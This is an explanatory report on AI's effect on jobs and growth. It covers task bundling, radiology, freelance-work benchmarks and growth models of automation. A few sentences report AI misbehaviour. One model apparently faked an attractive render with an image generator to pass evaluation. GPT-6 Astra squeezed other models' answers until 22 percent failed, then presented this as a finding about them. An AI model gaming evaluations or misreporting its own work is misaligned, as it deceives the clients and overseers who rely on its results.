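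Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, answers the general argument by distinguishing being worse at a task from not improving at it, which people often confuse. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. On LMCA, models score over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and researchers compare their scores with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, AI will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent. On a test of research taste, progress sped up around the start of 2026.

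Todd concedes that AI's research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. But verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work on such tasks, though they will take longer. Skills that AI learns on verifiable tasks also partly carry over to others.

The evidence is limited because a test needs some way of scoring answers. Once experts have rated a thousand philosophical arguments, matching their ratings is a fairly verifiable task. The hardest cases for Todd are decisions like which research programme to fund, where nobody knows for years whether the choice was good. Training directly on those results would be very slow, so fast progress there depends almost entirely on skills carrying over from other tasks.

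METR's test of evaluation design comes closer to that kind of work. A year ago METR rated the models "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". That fits Todd's claim that AI is improving at judgment, though METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet give them a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months.

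Single-try scores can overstate how reliable models are, even on easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, basing them on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

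Most trends in AI capability track whether an AI succeeds on a single try, but a firm that wants to leave an AI unsupervised needs it to succeed consistently. METR publishes 80 percent horizons, and because they have grown at about the same rate as the 50 percent ones, it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It has not measured a 99 percent horizon. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

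## Moving from tasks to whole jobs

Even if AI becomes reliable at many tasks, a list of those tasks won't show which jobs will disappear. Employers hire people for whole jobs, and a job can survive the automation of many of its tasks. Yet many forecasts count how many of the listed tasks each occupation contains and treat the occupations with the highest counts as the most likely to disappear.

The AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 may have sensed this when they put the full automation of every occupation 69 years later than machines that beat people at every task. Their instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, so slow adoption by firms can't explain the gap. Their answers are now mainly of historical interest. If some of them saw a real obstacle, it was probably the parts of a job that nobody thinks to list.

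### From a task list to a forecast

A forecast about a job takes five steps:

1. List the job's tasks.
2. Score each task for exposure, meaning whether AI could do it or speed it up.
3. Work out which exposed tasks an employer could separate from the rest and hand to AI.
4. Ask what the remaining human work is worth.
5. Ask how much more of the service customers would buy if it became cheaper.

Trouble comes from stopping after step 2. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, recalls that in 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 percent. A decade later the United States had 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 5 percent growth through 2034. It projected a 6 percent fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Both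 groups work with ledgers, but the accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client and signs the audit that a bank will rely on. (The bureau's projections are forecasts too, and could also turn out wrong.)

Step 1 is harder than it looks, because the list of tasks changes once AI takes over one of them. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against simply crossing exposed tasks off a checklist, since the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives an example from a research group that also makes podcasts. If AI becomes better than the staff at preparing questions for a guest, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups during the conversation. In an experiment in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI three of his own tasks, and it failed all three. Ho thought AI would probably manage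 the last of them by early 2029, but didn't expect to be out of a job by then.

Step 5 needs some arithmetic. If AI leaves a fraction h of the human hours behind each unit of a service, and customers buy g times as many units, employment changes by a factor of h × g. When h is 0.75, demand has to grow by a third to keep everyone employed. Whether it does depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and firms pass on all the savings, then with a constant elasticity

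employment after ÷ employment before = h^(1 − e)

If h is 0.75, employment falls 13 percent when e is 0.5, doesn't change when e is 1, and rises 15 percent when e is 1.5. The same technology can therefore reduce employment in one occupation and increase it in another.

### Radiology, ten years later

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

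Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) compares this with what happened. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. These products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen blurry images and help draft reports. Yet the field has a persistent shortage of radiologists, which the college calls a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

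So Hinton was right that AI would become important in reading scans, and roughly right about when. The number of cleared products can't settle his stronger claim, that AI would outperform radiologists, because a cleared tool may only measure organs. He was clearly wrong about the economics. There weren't plenty of radiologists, and better software for reading scans didn't make them unnecessary. If medical schools and hospitals had taken his advice, the shortage would now be worse.

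The five steps would have helped. Chicago Booth Review lists a radiologist's tasks as detecting abnormalities, checking them against patient histories, deciding how urgent they are, communicating the results and signing off on reports. The imaging products help with three of the five, since they detect abnormalities, assess urgency and draft reports that communicate the results, so exposure is 60 percent. Someone who thinks AI can also summarise a patient's history would put it at 80 percent. Neither figure shows how many radiologists a hospital needs.

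The forecast starts to fail because reading scans is hard to separate from the rest of a radiologist's job. Garicano points out that a radiologist who has spoken with the patient and reviewed the record reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. If a hospital gave all the reading to software and the rest to a person, that person would often have to look at the scan anyway. The remaining work stays valuable because it includes hard cases and consultations with surgeons, which few people can do.

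For the last step, suppose, with invented numbers, that reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time. Hours per scan then fall by a quarter, as in the case worked out above, and the number of radiologists falls only if demand grows by less than a third. In fact, radiologists were in strong demand for ten years despite their high exposure score. The shortage doesn't show that cheaper scans created the extra work, because demand rose partly as a result of the population ageing, which would have happened without AI.

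### What holds a bundle together

Radiology is also famous because the forecast failed. The same forecast about travel agents would have looked right, since their employment in the United States is more than 60 percent below its dot-com era peak. A theory of jobs has to explain both the failed forecast about radiology and the decline in travel agents.

Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu try to do this in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. They argue that employers pay for bundles of tasks, so AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of splitting the bundle. The formal version (Garicano, Li and Wu 2026) has a job with two tasks. AI can either assist with one of them while a person does the whole job, or do that task alone while a person does the other. If separating the tasks costs little, the bundle is weak. AI takes one task, the job becomes narrower, and workers lose out if a lower price doesn't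 raise demand for the product much. If separating them costs a lot, the bundle is strong, and the person keeps the whole job and does it better with AI's help.

Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work. For accountants and radiologists, separation costs more. Garicano gives three reasons why it might:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A routine customer-service call can turn into a delicate one halfway through. Wu spent time with a Chinese customer-service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years, and a senior manager there said that separating the two kinds of work would require too many switches between AI and people.
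- **Spillovers.** Doing one task makes a person better at another, as with the radiologist who has met the patient.
- **Joint responsibility.** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, it is hard to tell whose contribution was at fault. Clients and regulators want someone who is answerable for all of it.

In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano described an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can do the work alone, which is higher for messier jobs. AI helps the worker until it reaches this threshold, as cruise control helps a driver, and then replaces the worker, as a self-driving car would.

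The theory is convincing about past cases, but it is much harder to use for prediction. If a bundle is called strong only because the job survived, the theory can't explain why the job survived. Someone has to measure, before AI arrives, how much would be lost by separating the job's tasks. Garicano acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will last.

The cost of separation can also change suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where AI can run several adjoining steps as a "chain" without a person in between. In this model, gains from better AI are non-linear, and it can make sense to give AI a step that a person would do better.

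Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person an hour, and every handover between a person and AI takes the person 20 minutes. If AI does steps one, three and five, the person spends two hours working and 80 minutes on four handovers, saving 100 minutes of the original five hours. If AI then learns step two, the person has one hour of work and two handovers left, saving another 100 minutes. Once AI learns step four, the person's last 100 minutes disappear as well. Steps two and four each save as much time as the first three automated steps combined, so extrapolating from those three would badly underestimate the later savings.

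*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert role beside it. For example, if AI starts making the measurements that an assistant used to prepare for a specialist, the specialist can get them directly from the AI, which leaves the specialist's bundle intact but the assistant with no work.

### Why it matters which tasks go

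Autor and Thompson (2025) found in *Expertise* that when automation removes part of a job, the effect on pay depends on which part. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation eliminated the inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it eliminated the expert tasks.

Automating part of a job affects wages by changing how scarce qualified workers are. If a job loses its easy tasks, everyone in it has to be good at the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do can charge more. Automating the hard tasks instead lets more people do the job, and competition among them pushes wages down. This helps to explain why automating routine tasks has often raised wages in the occupations that had many of them, even as it reduced employment there.

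Travel agents fit the pattern. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, as the agents who stayed moved into planning luxury and personalised trips. But most agents left, and they didn't benefit from this rise. The average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left, even if nobody got a raise.

Lecture slides from MIT (2026) apply the idea to two occupations that each lose a quarter of their tasks:

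| Tasks automated | Productivity | Average expertise | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert quarter | Up | Down | Up | Flat or down |
| The inexpert quarter | Up | Up | Flat or down | Up |

An exposure score of 25 percent would not distinguish these two occupations. Giving each task a fixed difficulty score wouldn't solve the problem, because Autor and Thompson point out that the same task can be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another. For example, reconciling accounts may be a clerk's hardest task but an accountant's easiest.

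This means the past ten years of radiology may be a poor guide to the next ten. Tools that measure organs and flag urgent cases mostly take over the simpler work, which should support radiologists' pay. A tool that settled the hard cases would take over the expert work, and people with much less training might then be able to do the rest. Garicano mentions with approval a similar possibility, in which a nurse practitioner with AI diagnostic support handles cases that used to require a doctor. That would be good for the nurse practitioner and patients, but perhaps less good for the doctor.

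The effect also differs between people in the same job. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who have separate skills for separate tasks. When AI takes over one task, skill at the others matters more. If AI takes over drafting, a lawyer who drafts well but is awkward with clients may lose, while a colleague with the opposite strengths may benefit.

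### A test on whole projects

Most benchmarks test tasks, so they provide little evidence about whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by testing AI on whole pieces of paid work. It has 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

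The AI gets the client's brief and input files and has to produce the finished work. In one project, it must redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic images. Human evaluators then compare the result with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

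| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21 percent for the next-best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the gain large and important, and thinks it is enough on its own to show that the model can do things that were previously impossible, which is hard to dispute. Many sceptics cited the 2.5 percent figure a year ago, and it went out of date almost at once.

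Better models account for only part of the rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by July the testers were also using stronger software around the models, including a second AI that criticised the first one's work until it improved. They allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, each acceptable result would cost at most about $950, compared with an average fee of $600 for the human professional. At a success rate of 41.3 percent and the same limit, the maximum would be about $360.

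A client would also have to find out which results were acceptable. When the testers used an AI judge, it overstated the success of two new models by factors of 2.3 and 2.9. One model had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and nobody could catch this without opening the 3D file. So for now a person has to check the results, and that costs money too.

The index also doesn't support forecasting by how long the work takes people, since success rates didn't fall on longer projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

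The 41.3 percent figure is weaker evidence about jobs than it appears, because it comes from freelance projects that Scale AI chose for being complete and self-contained, with a clear brief and price. In Garicano's terms, clients had already found these pieces of work easy to separate from the rest. An employee's job also includes noticing that the company needs an advertisement, getting two departments to agree on it and dealing with the complaints afterwards.

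A test inside one organisation shows the difference. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met 65 percent of the standards a human employee would have to meet, and the testers counted this as failure because they would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and then presented this as a finding about those models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newest models still didn't meet the employee standard.

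Epoch's bar is higher than the Remote Labor Index's, since even a professional's work might not meet all of Epoch's standards. But AI has improved enough that the testers dropped one task, making basic charts, which AI now usually gets right the first time. Epoch has partly automated that task.

Freelancers could still have work even if AI scored 100 percent on the index, because clients can ask for work outside its fixed set of projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand is shifting towards new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

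### If AI does every task in the bundle better

All of the protection described so far depends on AI doing some of a job's tasks well and others badly. Someone who accepts the premise of superhuman AI can reply that this is temporary. Garicano grants that AI will keep improving, but the essay's customer-service example relies on AI handling "the routine well and the delicate poorly". An AI that outperformed people at virtually all cognitive tasks would handle the delicate calls well too.

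This reply defeats most of the bundling argument. Unpredictable demand protects workers because switching between AI and people is expensive, but nobody has to switch if AI can handle whatever the call turns into. Spillovers stop protecting workers too, because an AI that has read the record and questioned the patient can use what it learned when it reads the scan. Only joint responsibility still protects them, because it concerns who is accountable for the work rather than who does it best. Garicano himself says the real threat to workers is unbundling, which could leave them with "shells of jobs".

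But the premise is about cognitive work, and jobs also include other kinds of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks done with a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

The most obvious of these other things is physical work. A nurse has to lift patients, and a plumber has to reach the pipe. The need for physical work may not keep protecting these jobs either. Anthropic's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes Fable 5.2 controlling robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, and on a test with a simulated two-armed robot it beat most systems built for the purpose. These tasks are far simpler than work on a hospital ward, but even if the premise comes true soon, robotics may have improved by then.

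Legal responsibility is different because greater skill doesn't remove the need for it. Nobody can sue an AI or fire it in a way that satisfies angry customers, and Garicano argues that people accept a manager's unwelcome decision partly because the manager is accountable for it. He allows that AI could in principle acquire such standing, though the courts, registries and licensing bodies that give it to people took centuries to build. Until then, a person has to sign off on the AI's work, but this may not employ many people. If a radiologist now spends ten minutes on a scan and would need only two to approve an AI's report, a hospital would still be legally required to have radiologists, but it would need only a fifth as many for the same number of scans.

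Finally, some customers want a person. The economist Alex Imas, whose work Garicano discusses, expects spending to shift towards teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance as AI makes other things cheaper. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, the extra people would pay for something exclusive fell by half when a machine had made it. This is decent evidence that the preference exists, but the preference doesn't protect workers whom customers never see, such as payroll clerks.

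Nobody has a good estimate of how much work this covers in total. In his talk, Garicano guessed that clean, easily checked work makes up a few percent of jobs, and that work resting on authority and relationships will keep a double-digit share. Most careers are in between. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares are 5, 20 and 75 percent, and that under the premise the first group disappears and the second stays as it is. The 75 percent in the middle then keep only the hours that are physical or that customers or the law reserve for people.

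| Hours left to people in the middle group | Human work left, demand unchanged | Human work left, demand for the middle group's services doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% of today's | 80% |
| 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 35% |

These figures leave out new kinds of work, and the shares are only illustrative. They suggest that human employment could continue even if the premise is true, but that the messiness of most jobs would protect little of it if the messy part takes up only a tenth of the week. The second group might shrink too. Advising a president depends heavily on authority and trust, yet Jason Furman thought that ten people with AI could do most of the work of thirty-five. If the whole group shrank in that proportion, every figure in the table would drop by about another 14 points.

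## Estimating the effect on economic growth

When AI takes over part of people's work, the economy can produce more because those people can do something else. Estimates of how much more differ widely. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth over a decade. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. For comparison, US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year on average over the past 150 years.

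Both estimates are defensible given their authors' assumptions. The authors disagree about how much work AI will do and how soon, how much the economy depends on the work that AI can't do, and whether AI will also speed up invention.

### Share of costs times saving

The simplest method multiplies the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving. If AI makes tasks that account for 10 percent of all costs 20 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 2 percent, and the country can produce about 2 percent more with the same workers and machines. Economists justify this with Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Acemoglu's estimate needs four inputs:

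| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do or speed up | 20% of all tasks |
| Part of these worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | A little over half |
| Saving on labour | 27% |

With labour at 54 percent of costs, the product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.54 × 0.27, or about 0.7 percent. This is the cumulative ten-year gain in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

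The inputs describe much weaker AI than today's. Acemoglu took the 27 percent from early experiments in which people used AI for professional writing and customer support, and the 23 percent from research on computer vision. An agent that finishes a day's programming by itself saves far more than 27 percent of the labour. Suppose instead that AI can help with half of all tasks, that half of those are worth automating, and that labour costs on them fall by half. The same multiplication then gives nearly 7 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached a similar figure, 0.7 percentage points a year, in a 2024 reply to Acemoglu that Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

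Even with better inputs, the method is unsuitable for large changes. A 0.7 percent fall in costs raises output by about 0.7 percent, but a 30 percent fall lets the same resources produce 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much, a gain of 43 percent. The gain is larger still if people switch to buying more of whatever has become cheaper.

The method can also greatly overestimate the effect on growth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed at about 2 percent. As computing became cheaper, people bought vastly more of it, but each further improvement mattered less because something else limited what they could do with it. Multiplying the improvement by computing's original share of the economy leaves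 out this diminishing effect.

### The bottleneck formula

Growth economists apply to AI an idea from Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, that the weakest part of a process limits the whole. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. For AI, the weakest part is called a bottleneck, a task that nobody has automated and that limits output however cheap the other tasks become.

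The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, the economy can get by without a scarce task by using more of the others. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. At zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels for each engine and a fifth adds nothing. Most growth models of AI put σ below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

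Suppose that output depends on a large number of equally important tasks, and that workers start out spread evenly across them. If xᵢ is the amount of task i, output is

Y = (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

AI now makes a share s of the tasks free. The long-run gain has two parts:

1. The workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then has 1/(1 − s) times as many workers as before, so output rises by that factor.
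2. The free tasks stop holding anything back. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and an unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero. The free tasks therefore drop out of the average, which multiplies output by (1 − s)^(1/ρ), or (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Multiplying the two parts gives

output per worker after ÷ output per worker before = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* gives the same result if the capital that does the automated tasks becomes unlimited. The table shows how many times larger output per worker becomes.

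| Share of tasks that become free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 62.4% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

The 62.4 percent in the second row is roughly the share of US workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and it represents all cognitive work. Between the last two rows, AI takes over only four more tasks in every hundred, but output rises by a further factor of 5 to 25 because the share left to people falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. If AI does 100 percent of tasks, the formula sets no upper limit on output. The growth estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI is assumed to do "virtually all tasks" or "all tasks".

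The restriction to cognitive work matters just as much. An AI that did 95 percent of cognitive work would be doing about 59 percent of all work, since cognitive work is 62.4 percent of the total (0.95 × 0.624 = 0.593). Output per worker would then rise by a factor of 2.5 to 6, compared with 20 to 400 in the third row.

These numbers aren't forecasts. They assume that AI's work, including the chips and electricity it uses, costs nothing, and that buildings and machines eventually grow at the same rate as output. They leave out new kinds of task and any improvement in the work that people still do. They also assume that a payroll clerk who becomes an electrician is as good as existing electricians.

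If the displaced workers don't find other work, the first part of the gain disappears. With 62.4 percent of tasks free and σ at 0.5, output per person in the original workforce rises to 2.7 times its original level instead of 7.1 times. With σ near 0, it barely rises. A forecast of permanent mass unemployment is therefore inconsistent with the gains in the table, which come partly from displaced workers doing other work.

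The formula also doesn't give a growth rate, which depends on how long the rise in output takes. If output per worker rises by a factor of 2.7 over 20 years, that adds about 5 percentage points a year to growth. If the same rise takes 50 years, it adds about 2. In both cases the extra growth then stops, unless AI takes over more tasks.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, give examples of very large improvements in productivity that can add little to GDP. Software is about 2 percent of GDP. If it became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. They also assume that tasks a remote worker could do account for half of all wages, or a third of GDP. If AI did all of these tasks with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 19 percent (the paper gives 18).

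This seems to contradict the table above, where free cognitive work multiplies output several times over. The main reason is that Jones and Tonetti's calculation includes only the second part of the gain. Everyone who did the automated work simply stops contributing. Keeping their shares and a σ of 0.3, the gain grows as the economy adjusts:

| What has adjusted | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
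| Nothing | 1.19 times |
| Freed workers have moved to the remaining jobs | 1.48 times |
| Machines and buildings have also grown in step with output | 2.7 times |

The 18 percent is a reasonable estimate of the immediate effect of automating cognitive work, but the eventual effect could be larger.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in the US private sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Aghion and colleagues attribute this kind of pattern to Baumol's cost disease, in which the activities that improve fastest, such as farming, become cheaper and shrink as a share of spending.

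In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch to machines when the costs are equal. The gain comes later because machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The historical evidence is less certain than these figures suggest, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms automated each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic."

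The simulations also let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. In the first simulation, AI continues the past pattern of the whole private sector. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

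Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test for whether growth will explode:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people's productivity + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ yearly growth in output

Here x is the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. In the private sector that rate is 1.7 percent a year, so Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. In the computer industry it is 4 percent a year, so Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the full model, Φ for the private sector is 0.95, just below the threshold, and the sector's growth rate eventually rises to 19 percent a year but takes centuries to get close.

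A small error in the historical data could change whether the first simulation produces a growth explosion. In that simulation, the results don't visibly differ for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. The paper is therefore much better evidence that an explosion would start slowly than that none will happen.

However, neither simulation tests the premise. If AI took over all cognitive work in ten years, the share of work left to people would shrink by 9 or 10 percent a year, more than twice as fast as in the computer-industry simulation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. But part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The Bayesian Investor post predicts that automation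 will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks. They treat a new technology as a new way to do an old task, so tilling the soil is the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox or with a GPS-guided tractor. They do this partly because, in a world of weak links, adding a task could reduce output by creating another possible bottleneck. But people also find ways to do without a task. Online banking made many branch visits unnecessary without a machine that imitated the clerk. If firms can redesign their work around whatever is scarce, bottlenecks will limit output less in the long run than at first. Jones and Tonetti have no direct evidence on how much firms could do this when the cheap input is intelligence.

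A great deal can change even if total growth stays low. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards despite cost disease. For example, Conversable Economist suggests that extra decades of healthy life from medical research could matter more to people than any effect on output. The harms could also come before the growth, because an attacker needs to damage only one link in the chain, whereas faster growth requires automating the vast majority of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software could hack the financial system or a virology lab.

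### How growth could become explosive

In the bottleneck formula, AI brings one large gain and then growth returns to normal. The case for explosive growth depends on feedback, where extra output produces still more output. Aghion and colleagues distinguish between a growth rate that rises without limit and output that becomes infinite by a fixed date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so in practice the second result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

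One source of feedback is capital that reproduces itself. At present a factory that buys more machines also needs more workers, so extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains. If machines did every task, including building more machines, doubling their number would double output. The growth rate would then be

investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation + growth in technology

Suppose a fully automated country has capital worth 2.5 years of output, so each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year. If the country invests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent, without any improvement in technology. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11 percent. If the country then also doubles its investment rate, growth reaches 27 percent. So even with full automation,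 growth becomes explosive only if the machines keep getting better.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. This weakens the case for predicting such growth from superhuman AI alone, because AI that is superhuman only at cognitive tasks could automate much of research long before it could automate production.

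The other source of feedback is AI that produces ideas. A factory can use a machine in only one place, but any number of factories can use the same design at once. In the simplest version of the argument, technology A improves at a rate

growth in A = g × (A ÷ starting level of A)^φ

where g is the starting growth rate. If φ is above zero, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and technology becomes infinite after 1/(φ × g) years. With φ at 0.5 and g at 2 percent, that takes 100 years. With g at 10 percent, it takes 20. If φ is zero, growth stays constant, and if φ is negative, growth slows down. An explosion in this mathematical sense can thus be slower than an ordinary economic boom for several decades.

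Aghion and colleagues show that automating half of production and half of research can be enough if σ equals 1, so that no task is essential, and better technology raises output sufficiently. If σ is below 1, every task must be automated in their model, because any remaining workers become the bottleneck.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Research also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

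The two feedback loops can accelerate growth together even if each would fade alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 6 percent through better research tools and 5 percent through a larger economy. The combined 11 percent is larger than the original 10 percent, so growth accelerates.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues describe as simple, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The simulation relies on trends in AI progress, so it is subject to all the uncertainty about AI speeding up AI research. The six-year estimate is much less certain than the finding that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks.

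| Route to explosive growth | What machines must do | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reproducing capital | Every task in production, including physical ones | Machines outgrow their own wear and keep improving |
| Automated research | Every research task | φ is above zero |
| Partial automation | A large enough share of production and research | σ is at least 1 |
| Linked research sectors | All software research and a little of everything else | The loops outweigh diminishing returns, and automation keeps ahead of bottlenecks |
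| Superintelligence | Cognitive tasks | AI greatly speeds up invention for physical work |

The last route, also from Aghion and colleagues, is closest to the premise. They accept that physical tasks are essential, so a superintelligent AI might have only a modest direct effect on output. But its indirect effect could be enormous if it found a way to make physical work far more productive.

### What could stand in the way

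One objection is that ideas keep getting harder to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where a better fisherman still can't catch fish that aren't in the pond. AI may have one advantage over human researchers, who need longer and longer training to reach the frontier of a field. It might be able to absorb much more of what is already known.

Growth could still explode if new ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough. Jones and Tonetti assume that research spending has to grow by 3 percent for ideas to grow by 1 percent, and their computer-industry simulation still produces explosive growth. An explosion does require stronger feedback when ideas are harder to find, so it matters how much more research machines could do.

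Some research also can't go faster than the process it studies. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for trial results. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the drug would still take six years, so research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. AI could also help by choosing better candidates and running more trials at once, and good simulations might replace some trials. But a five-year trial still takes five years, however many others run alongside it. Software experiments are much quicker, which is one reason to expect research to accelerate first in software.

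Jones gives a different example of a bottleneck in research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That is true of most research today, but choosing a hypothesis is a cognitive task, so under the premise that AI is superhuman, it would do this better than people.

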